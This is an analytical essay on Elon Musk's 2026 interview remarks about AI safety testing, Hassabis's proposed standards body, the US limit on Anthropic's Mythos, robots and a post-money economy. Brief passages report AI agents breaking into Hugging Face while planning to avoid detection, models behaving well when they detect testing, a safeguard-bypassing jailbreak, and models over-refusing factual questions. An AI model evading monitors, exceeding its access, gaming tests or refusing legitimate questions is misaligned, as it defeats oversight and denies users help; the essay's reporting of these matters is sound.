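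The difference matters because the belief that nobody can stop AI makes it harder to stop. In Gan's model, racing and cooperating are both stable, and each country races if it expects the other to. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses argued, much as Musk did, that limiting AI was neither possible nor desirable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". A senator who believes that has little reason to draft a law. Musk has far more listeners than Dally. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Musk was backing a call to slow AI down less than two months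 after the interview.

### The power to limit a release

Musk also contradicted himself in the interview. About ten minutes after saying he saw no way to stop AI, he said that if a company would not deal with a new model's dangers, its competitors should alert the government, which could then "limit the release of that model". Minton Beddoes pointed out that the American government had already held back Anthropic's Mythos, and Musk replied, "I think they should have that power." In futurexlab's version, he adds that only the American and Chinese governments really have the power to act, but Cockatoo's version of that sentence doesn't name the speaker.

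The most charitable reading is that Musk was distinguishing between stopping a single model and stopping AI as a whole. A government might hold back one dangerous model for a few weeks while the technology kept advancing, just as an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft but could not have prevented the invention of flight. This reading also fits his reply to the rocket question, where he said that people could still try to make the bad outcome less likely. He probably meant something like this, and it is a reasonable position.

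But he conceded more than he seemed to realise. A government that can hold back one model can hold back the next, and if it does so often enough, it slows product releases across the industry. If Washington and Beijing both have this power, they can agree to use it together, which would be a modest version of the agreement Gan describes. Musk can then claim only that they will not choose to do so.

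A limit on releases also applies only after the developer has trained the model and copies exist. The developer's staff may already be using it to build the next one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which no rule about releases would have prevented.

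## The proposal that rival companies test each other's models

The appeal to government was the last step in a plan that Musk thought the AI companies could start on their own. It was the most concrete thing he said about safety. According to the transcript of The Economist's full video, it has four steps:

1. The leading AI companies hold regular calls about safety and security. Musk first suggested one every few weeks, and later one every week or two.
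2. Before a company releases a model far more intelligent than any existing one, its competitors get a week or two to test it. They use an API, an interface through which outside software sends a model requests and gets answers back, so the maker never hands over the model itself.
3. The competitors warn the maker about any dangers they find, and can recommend a delay.
4. If the model is very dangerous and its maker does nothing, they ask the American or Chinese government to limit its release.

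In Cockatoo's version of the third step, competitors "recommend poisoning". Musk probably said "postponing", since he later talks about models that should be "delayed in release".

Musk thought the scheme should probably include the Chinese companies that make frontier models. That makes sense because the best downloadable models are Chinese, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. He wanted to start immediately and said six months was a long time to wait.

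Minton Beddoes doubted that people who insult each other on social media could work together like this. Musk said he was not a fan of Altman and that Altman had turned an open-source charity into a closed company worth $800 billion. He was much warmer about Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom he called "a very principled person", and said nobody he had met at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector". Musk had already discussed the idea with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in a conversation lasting a few hours, and supposed he would talk to Amodei too. When Minton Beddoes asked why the companies were not already testing each other's models, he gave no reason.

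### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published a different plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July, six days before the interview. It proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it.

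The new body would write tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. It would run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Any model that scored above a threshold on a set of benchmarks would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

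| | Musk | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Rival AI companies | A standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Models covered | Occasional breakthroughs, with no stated threshold | Every model above set benchmark scores |
| Time before release | One or two weeks | Up to 30 days |
| Government's role | Steps in if the maker ignores a serious danger | Oversees the body from the start |
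| If a model fails | Rivals warn the maker, then the government | Eventually, no access to the American market |

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. In his essay he wrote only that the board should include independent experts, but in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) he wanted independent members to hold a majority. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

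Altman and Amodei were closer to Hassabis than to Musk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that all three wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. Musk's plan would be faster because it needs no new institution, staff or law. He called it the "easy, quick thing" and said it could grow into something more, so the two plans are compatible. Minton Beddoes recalled that Musk had called Hassabis's proposal a good starting point for discussion.

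### Whether rivals make good testers

Musk's main argument was that competitors have the knowledge and the motive to find faults. He said that an official who is not working at the frontier of AI would struggle to judge whether a model was safe to release, while rivals would understand the risks and readily point them out.

He added another reason at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, on 15 September. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese account of the session, he compared developers to authors who can no longer see the mistakes in their own manuscripts. He also worried that developers tune their models to familiar tests, which teaches the models to pass without becoming safer. Developers would find it harder to prepare for several sets of tests written by other companies. This is a good argument for outside testing, but it applies equally to testers who are not competitors. Hassabis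 wants his standards body to keep some of its tests secret for the same reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already shown that rivals can test each other's models. In the summer of 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. The criticisms were useful, and neither company tried to stop the other from selling anything. But the models were already on the market, so neither company could gain by delaying the other's launch.

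Under Musk's plan, a company that exaggerates a fault might delay a rival's best product for weeks. As safeguards, he proposes having several companies test each model and allowing only a government to block it. Other testers could try to reproduce an alleged fault, and a company that kept raising false alarms would lose credibility.

Collusion is harder to prevent. The same few companies would test each other repeatedly, and each would know that harsh treatment of a rival's model invites harsh treatment of its own. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that many security experts believe users can get round the safeguards of every current model. No company therefore has much reason to insist on a standard that its own models would fail. Commercial ties add to the problem, since Musk's company would be testing the models of Anthropic, one of its largest customers.

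### What Amazon told the White House

Musk cited the American government's June action against Anthropic's Mythos as evidence that companies spot dangers before governments do. He said that Amazon, not anyone in government, had worked out that Mythos posed a cybersecurity risk.

He was right about what set off the government's action. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, for general use. Herrera and Nolan report that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards, that gave them information useful for a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

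The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. It then barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night. This was the first time the American government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The government lifted the restrictions after two and a half weeks of negotiation.

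But Amazon discovered that Fable's safeguards could fail, not that Mythos was dangerous. Anthropic had said Mythos was dangerous in April, when it gave access to only 12 partners, including Amazon, and coordinated with American security agencies. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes.

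Amazon competes with Anthropic in developing AI models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in the company. That investment makes its warning more believable, because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. It also makes the case weaker evidence for Musk's theory that competition will make companies report each other. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says at least five other companies also called officials. They would be better examples if they were Anthropic's competitors, but Axios does not name them.

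Musk said the government had stepped in because Anthropic was not dealing with the danger, as it would under his plan. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the fault or paused access. But Anthropic's side said that the jailbreak was simple, that other models allowed the same thing, and that the government had given no details of the threat. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the model the sort of questions that people defending a computer system would ask.

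The episode supports part of Musk's case. Amazon had its result within two days of Fable's launch, so a week of testing beforehand would probably have exposed the fault while Anthropic could still fix it quietly. But the episode also shows that finding a fault is easier than agreeing on how serious it is. Musk's plan has no neutral expert to settle such disagreements, so they would fall to the officials he considers unqualified to judge them.

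### The film industry's example

Musk also cited the precedent of the Motion Picture Association, the big American studios' trade body, which runs the film rating system. He said this system "seems to have worked quite well". At the All-In Summit, he said the film industry had chosen to regulate itself to avoid government censorship.

The history broadly supports him. In April 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that governments could keep children from material that adults were free to see, and the film industry introduced its ratings that November. But this means the studios acted under a credible threat of regulation, which weakens the case for leaving government until last.

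The film ratings also differ from Musk's plan because a board of parents with no other connection to the industry assigns them, rather than rival studios. Film-makers' fees cover the cost. This system is much closer to Hassabis's independent, industry-funded body than to competitor testing.

A mistake also does far less harm in film than in AI. A rating tells parents what to expect, and a producer who dislikes it can release the film without one. A child may see something upsetting if the board is too lenient, but the same leniency among AI companies may lead them to release a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

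### Secrets, competition law and time

Minton Beddoes asked whether Altman would expect Musk to steal his ideas. Musk replied that competitors would test the model only through an API. A company's customers get much the same access on the day of release, so a rival would get it only a week or two early. He told the All-In audience that the maker's logs would show whether a tester was trying to copy the model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He also suggested that companies make their testing tools open source.

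The logs would help, but the maker could read the tester's questions in them and learn how the tester looks for faults. Publishing the tools would reveal even more about the tester's methods and let developers prepare for the tests, which Musk wanted to avoid. Companies are already nervous about testers who do not compete with them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say over what such testers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

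The problem is worst with the Chinese companies Musk wanted to include. US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a bill to help AI companies warn each other about Chinese attempts to extract their data. Companies that want such a law are unlikely to give a Chinese competitor early access to their best model.

Banks and Schiff's bill would also exempt from competition law the sharing of information about cyber and biological threats and loss of control over AI. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision by four companies to hold back a fifth company's product could look like one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no exemption to cooperate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He is probably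 right about sharing warnings, but joint delays carry more legal risk. Musk's plan reduces that risk by letting competitors recommend a delay that only the government could compel.

Amazon showed that a week or two is enough to find some faults, but others take longer. Testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon may require laboratory work. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and testers who use an ordinary API usually cannot look inside the model to check. Musk told the All-In audience that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had planned how to avoid detection.

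### Government testers and public accountability

In doubting officials, Musk overlooks governments that have hired specialists. In 2023 Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test frontier models. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Government testers have no product to protect or promote, and they can draw on secret intelligence about weapons and hackers. But they may lack the companies' latest knowledge, and they usually depend on the companies for access.

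The American government was already taking on more of this testing when Musk spoke. In June Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models. After seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after tests with the Commerce Department. So officials had just helped review a frontier model, which Musk said they would find difficult, though this doesn't show how well they did it.

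Minton Beddoes told Musk that people would worry about leaving such decisions to a group of model builders. His plan does little to address that worry, because he did not say that the companies would publish their findings, and the public would not take part in the calls. If every company decided that a risk was acceptable, nobody outside would hear about it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) raised a similar objection to an offer that AI executives had made to G7 leaders in June. It recommended that governments and civil society help set the standards, and that there be a means of enforcing the results.

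Government testing isn't always open either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that in August the American government was keeping its rules for frontier models private, which annoyed smaller developers. Another option is independent testing firms, which Anthropic and OpenAI have been using more. But Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many doubts about these firms' independence and the science behind their tests.

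### What had come of it by December 2026

Musk told Minton Beddoes that competitor testing should begin immediately. Eight weeks later, at the All-In Summit, he was still describing it as something the companies could start at once. By early December, no regular calls of the kind he wanted had become public, nor had any competitor tests of an unreleased model. Private contacts may have gone further. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to an agreement, but there is no public sign that they completed it.

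Musk could have gone first by inviting competitors to test the next version of Grok before its release, but he did not offer to do so in the interview. His company also did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that even these companies do not show each other unreleased models.

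Hassabis's idea made more progress. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that his essay had prompted the talks. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it. By the end of the month it was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

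The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but Trump was dismissing fears about AI as "a hoax". The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That made Hassabis's plan more like Musk's, since the industry would now act first, but Musk's company was not one of the three.

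## The claim of abundance: robots, output and work

Musk was cheerful about machines he did not expect to control because he thought they would make everyone rich. According to the transcript of The Economist's full video, he told Minton Beddoes that the most likely outcome was an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of", provided there was no World War III. He admitted that this might sound preposterous and suggested checking the prediction in 2036. At Davos in January he had set a broader condition, predicting abundance for "the benign scenario" and saying he didn't want to end up in a *Terminator* film.

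### How robots would produce it

Musk said AI can do remarkable things with information but has no "end effectors", the engineers' term for the gripper or tool at the end of a robot's arm. Humanoid robots would supply them. Each robot would have some intelligence of its own, and a large AI model would manage it. Since an economy consists of producing goods and providing services, he argued, vast numbers of robots with vast amounts of intelligence would create a "quasi-infinite economy".

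Musk had said at Davos that economic output is the average productivity of a robot multiplied by the number of robots, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He predicted that robots would outnumber people and meet human needs so completely that nobody could think of anything else to ask for.

The formula is weak because it treats productivity and the number of robots as independent. A robot with no steel to weld produces nothing, however clever it is, so if robots multiply faster than steel, the average robot produces less. Some of the things people want, such as coastline for beach houses, are also fixed in quantity, and robots can't make more of them.

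Musk did not tell Minton Beddoes how many robots he had in mind. Replacing all human workers would take a minimum of roughly 900 million, though this calculation is not his. About 3.6 billion people work, and a robot that ran around the clock could put in the hours of four people on 40-hour weeks. The estimate assumes that each robot would work as well as a person.

### What a 1,000% rise would mean

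While explaining why governments could create money without causing inflation, Musk supposed that output might rise by "a thousand percent", the one number he used for the size of the boom. He was illustrating a point about prices and attached no date to the figure, so it is not a forecast for 2036.

It is still a useful measure of what he was imagining. A rise of 1,000% makes output eleven times as large. If that took ten years, the yearly growth rate g would have to satisfy

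(1 + g)¹⁰ = 11

which gives about 27% a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, and at that pace it would take 81 years to grow elevenfold. China managed roughly 10% a year for three decades, one of the fastest long booms on record, and even that rate takes 25 years.

Elevenfold growth would also fall well short of a quasi-infinite economy. The world now produces about $14,000 a year per person. Eleven times that is a little over $150,000, which is less than twice what America produces per person today. Shared evenly, that output would end poverty, but people would still have to choose between a bigger house and a longer holiday.

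### Why growth could accelerate

Growth is normally slow partly because machines need people. A company that buys a second digger needs a second driver, and the number of workers hardly changes from year to year, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. A good enough robot could do the work of both the digger and the driver. Investment would then add workers as well as machines, and the new workers could build more of both.

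The growth rate of a robot workforce that builds its own successors is

g = r × v / c − w

where v is the value of a robot's work in a year after paying for energy and materials, c is the cost of a new robot, r is the share of v that owners spend on new robots, and w is the share of robots that wear out each year.

A cost of about $30,000 is in line with Tesla's hopes. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting of 3 December, says the cost of making Optimus is approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. Tesla has been taking orders for that car at $29,990, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a $30,000 robot does $30,000 worth of work a year, that its owner reinvests 40% of this in more robots, and that a tenth of all robots wear out annually. The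 robot workforce then grows by 30% a year. If robots last only two years, half wear out annually and the workforce shrinks by 10% a year, so durability matters as much as price. The whole economy would not grow at the robots' rate until robots did most of the work.

Some researchers expect even faster growth. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued that AI could first direct human workers so well that physical output rose about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then take over and could double in number roughly once a year with existing physical technology. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, were more guarded in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They examined nine objections to growth about ten times faster than today's and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they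 concluded only that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, and they left open the questions of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

### What could hold it back

Most production needs many things at once. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make this central to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), arguing that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth, however much the others improve.

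A simple version of their model gives the size of the effect. Let machines do a share s of today's work at no cost, and let all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which get no faster. Total output then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily people can use more of what has become cheap in place of what has not. If σ is 0, they need everything in fixed proportions. Economists often use values below 1 for broad categories such as food, health care and housing.

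| Share of work machines do free | Rise in output if σ = 0 | Rise in output if σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

If machines did half of all work for free, the world would be two to four times as rich. An elevenfold rise would require them to do between 70% and 91% of all work, and a quasi-infinite economy would require them to do practically all of it. Musk's claim that AI will do "everything, everything" is therefore crucial. If robots can do nearly every job but not all of them, the remaining jobs will limit how rich the world can become.

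Musk's starting point, that AI lacks hands, also appears in economic research. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania told Fortune (2026), in an interview about Musk's predictions, that AI was getting cheaper but robots remained expensive and therefore hard to scale. She and her colleague Konrad Kording have modelled an economy with an intelligence sector and a physical sector that depend on each other. In their model, the benefit of extra intelligence levels off if the physical sector doesn't keep up, no matter how fast AI improves. Musk would presumably agree and say that this is why he is building robots.

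Some bottlenecks are much more serious than others. Raw materials for the robots are a minor problem. At about 60 kilograms each, 900 million robots would weigh 54 million tonnes, equal to about 3% of the world's annual steel output. Electricity to move them is manageable too. Tesla said in 2022 that its prototype used about 500 watts while walking, so 900 million of them would need 450 gigawatts, slightly less than America's average consumption. The mines and factories they work in and the AI that manages them would need far more, and Musk already considers electricity the limit on AI outside China. At Davos, Larry Fink said electricity supply was growing by 3 or 4% a year at most. Musk answered that a square of solar panels 100 miles on a side could supply the whole United States.

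Regulation can delay even a finished product. At Davos, Musk said he hoped Europe would approve Tesla's supervised driving software the following month. 凤凰网's report puts approval in Finland and Italy only in the last quarter of 2026. Regulators will face harder questions about a humanoid robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed than about a car with a driver behind the wheel.

At the sceptical end, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that companies could profitably give to AI in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14.4%. Both figures now look much too low, since AI was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by the summer of 2026. But even if the share of tasks is ten times as high and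 the saving three times as high, productivity rises by only about 20% over the decade. Acemoglu's method suits small changes and leaves out robots that build robots, so it can't rule out Musk's scenario, but it does suggest that cheaper office work alone won't produce the abundance he predicts.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Tesla has started making Optimus in quantity but will not say how many it has made. The best numbers come from The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which reported in September that output had risen about tenfold in a few months. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) gives that report's weekly figures: a few dozen robots in the second quarter and several hundred in August, with managers aiming for more than 1,000 by the end of the year.

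Tesla uses most of those robots internally for testing, training and collecting data. The ones working in its factories do specific, programmed tasks in closely supervised areas. Tesla does not intend to sell this version, because the commercial one has to meet stricter durability standards.

Musk has been fairly open with investors about the difficulties. In an earnings call that AllMind transcribed, held while Tesla was still fitting out its Fremont factory in California, he said no humanoid robot could yet do generalised tasks, though he expected Optimus to be the first that could. He said the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He also warned that production would start slowly because no supply chain existed for the parts. The economists' bottleneck problem applies here to a single product. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits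 how fast the robot can be built, as 易 (2026) explains in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The hand is the hardest part. On the October earnings call, Musk said that fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but still survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal as skin does (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He also wanted to be sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use. By the formula above, robots that wore out that fast could never build their own replacements for anything close to $30,000 each.

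Training is the other obstacle. Tesla's cars collect driving data as their owners drive, but no such fleet of robots exists. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) adds that the robots will start from human data and then learn by repeated trial in simulation and the real world.

Musk's record on Optimus resembles his record elsewhere. Electrek reports that in January 2025 he promised 10,000 robots that year, and that a year later he admitted none were doing useful work, although he had told the Davos audience that same month that some were doing simple tasks in the factory. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) records the plan for a production line.

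| When Musk spoke | Target for Optimus | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025 | A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Mostly in place by October, but at least a year from full speed |
| January 2026 | More complex factory tasks by the end of 2026 | Open; in September the robots were still doing programmed tasks under supervision |
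| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Now deliveries to outside companies around then, with homes later |
| December 2026 | A useful robot made at scale around the last quarter of 2027 | Open |

The December target repeats the one from October, so it did not slip in those six weeks. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk did not give a number of robots with the target, and that Tesla's report still shows a dash instead of a figure for Optimus capacity.

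Other companies have similar problems. Lambert thinks China's XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla. Figure, an American start-up, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. This was real factory work, but the robots were repeating a single task.

If Tesla was making about 500 robots a week in August, or 26,000 a year, its output would have to grow 2.7-fold every year for ten years to meet a target of 900 million by the end of 2036. In the last of those years it would make some 570 million robots, about six times the number of cars and trucks the world now produces annually. Tesla's car business grew extraordinarily fast between 2012 and 2022, by about 86% a year, but that rate would be much too slow to meet the target. Tesla has begun building a second Optimus factory in Austin, with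 a long-term design capacity of ten million robots a year. At full capacity, the Austin and Fremont factories together would need about 80 years to make 900 million.

Rival manufacturers would share the work of building the robots, and robots that could build robots would speed it up. But Musk was talking about money becoming irrelevant in 2036, and nobody has yet shown a humanoid robot that can do an ordinary range of jobs. Earlier in 2026, according to Electrek, he told investors that it was "impossible to predict" how fast Tesla would make its humanoid robots.

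### Optional work

In the world Musk described, people would work only if they felt like it. He compared work to growing vegetables. Nobody has to do it, and the shop sells plumper tomatoes, but it is "a nice touch" when a friend serves something from the garden. Minton Beddoes gave the similar example of chess, which people still play against each other although computers play better.

Musk had used the vegetable example before, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reports that he predicted then that work would become optional in 10 to 20 years. His prediction for 2036 matches the early end of that range.

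Gardening is optional because the gardener has an income from somewhere else, which the comparison leaves out. Musk's answer was a "universal high income" paid by the state. The case for it depends on what happens to money and prices, and it assumes that people mainly want the products of work. On the Moonshots podcast, Musk acknowledged that a person who can have everything might not want that future, "because it means that your job won't matter", and he expected social unrest as well as high incomes.

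When Fink asked about human purpose at Davos, Musk replied that a society could not have both work that has to be done and abundance for all. He reasoned that if only some people could do the necessary work, abundance wouldn't reach everyone. That doesn't follow, because rich countries already support children, students and pensioners through other people's work, and a society with a little necessary work left could share it out in short shifts. Musk's quasi-infinite economy would need robots to do everything, but a very comfortable life for everyone would require less automation.

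### The bumpy road

Musk told Minton Beddoes twice that the way there would be bumpy. He reminded her that "computer" was once a job title, and that banks used to fill whole buildings with people calculating interest. Few people would want that job back. He said the difference this time was that the pace of change had "radically accelerated".

Musk's own timetable implies a harder transition than he suggested. He expects AI to take over anything a person does at a computer or on a phone "very soon", but abundant food, housing and transport depend on robots, which would take longer. Office workers would therefore lose their wages years before the things they buy became abundant. Minton Beddoes thought voters might turn to revolution or nationalisation in the meantime, and Musk did not explain how governments should manage the transition.

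She also asked whether he was closer to Dario Amodei's view of the pace. Amodei had told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Musk first complained that Amodei had frightened people about Mythos and then released it. He eventually said AI would do any job better than any person, a broader claim than Amodei's, but he did not say how many people would be out of work or when.

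Employers also don't replace workers as soon as AI can do their jobs. Even if Musk was right that AI could already do half of all white-collar jobs in December 2025, nearly all the people in those jobs still had them. Employers replace staff much more slowly than AI improves.

Two 2025 studies of American jobs reached different conclusions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used payroll records and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. That autumn, the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole labour market and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. Both could be right, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Both also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can work alone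 for much longer than earlier ones.

Neither study found losses on the scale of Amodei's forecast. Unemployment of 10% would mean about 17 million Americans out of work, nine or ten million more than in 2025.

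## The claim that money will not matter and prices will fall

Early in the interview, Minton Beddoes asked Musk how his companies would make money in ten years, and he replied, "Money won't matter in 2036." Half an hour later, she asked what people without jobs would live on. According to the transcript of The Economist's full video, he said the US Treasury should "just simply issue people checks". When she objected that this would cause inflation, he predicted that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation". *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, Kanchwala's report for India's Free Press Journal, quotes the last two remarks in the same words.

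Musk made three separate claims, and each could be true without the others. Prices can fall while everybody still works for wages. Sending checks may be the best way to help people who lose their jobs, even if it raises prices. If money stopped mattering, nobody would need a check or care about prices.

### From "long term" to 2036

Musk had set out most of this in November 2025 on a podcast hosted by the Indian stockbroker Nikhil Kamath, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. "Long term, I think money disappears as a concept," he said. He described money as a database for allocating labour, and said a trillion dollars would be useless on a desert island because there would be nobody to hire. If robots do all the work, there is no human labour left to allocate.

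Musk did expect energy to keep its value. He told Kamath it was "the true currency", since no government can create it by passing a law. Kamath objected that solar satellites would make energy free too, in which case it couldn't store wealth. Musk replied that people can't really store wealth anyway and only accumulate numbers they can use to persuade others to do things.

In June 2026 Musk told Diamandis that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being…’*). Six weeks later he put the date at 2036, the year Minton Beddoes had asked him to describe.

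Musk had already proposed the checks in April, when he posted on X that federal checks were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI and pinned the post to his profile. *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) covers a similar proposal from June.

### The ratio of money to goods

Musk told Minton Beddoes that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". Economists express the relationship he had in mind as

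M × V = P × Q

where M is the amount of money in the economy, V is the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar, P is the average price level and Q is the quantity of goods and services they buy in a year. Both sides measure the same thing, total spending. Rearranging gives P = M × V / Q.

Musk's ratio, M / Q, leaves out V. He also confused the level of prices with inflation, the rate at which that level rises. He then gave the rule more accurately, saying that prices fall if output grows faster than money. He called this "just a statement of fact", though it is true only as long as V stays the same.

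In Musk's thousand-percent illustration, Q becomes eleven times as large. If the government makes M ten times as large and V doesn't change, prices fall to 10/11 of their old level, a drop of about 9%. Over ten years, that is less than 1% a year, which most shoppers would hardly notice. The table shows how much the result depends on the other variables.

| Case | Money (M) | Speed of spending (V) | Output (Q) | Prices (P) |
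|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's illustration | × 10 | Unchanged | × 11 | Down 9% |
| People spend money 50% faster | × 10 | × 1.5 | × 11 | Up 36% |
| People spend money half as fast | × 10 | × 0.5 | × 11 | Down 55% |
| Money doubles before output has grown much | × 2 | Unchanged | × 1.1 | Up 82% |
| Nobody creates any new money | Unchanged | Unchanged | × 11 | Down 91% |
| The central bank keeps inflation at 2% for ten years | × 13.4 | Unchanged | × 11 | Up 22% |

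V does change. In the United States it roughly halved between 1997 and the spring of 2020, by the usual broad measure of money. *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*, a reply to the interview from the Mises Institute, a free-market think-tank, identifies this as the flaw in Musk's theory. If people want to hold more cash, they spend it more slowly and prices fall, even if the money supply and output haven't changed.

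AI could raise or lower V. Workers who fear for their jobs would probably save more, which would lower it. But anyone who believed Musk about 2036 would have good reason to spend their savings before money stopped mattering. If enough people did that, V and prices would rise, which would work against the deflation he also predicts.

### When the checks come before the goods

On Musk's timetable, office workers would need the checks some years before output had multiplied, so in those years the government would be adding money to an economy not much more productive than today's.

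America tried something similar during the pandemic. Washington sent households three rounds of checks while the Federal Reserve, the central bank, bought large amounts of government debt. The money supply grew by about 40% in two years, and inflation reached 9% in June 2022. Disrupted supply chains and higher energy prices also contributed, as the equation predicts, by holding down Q.

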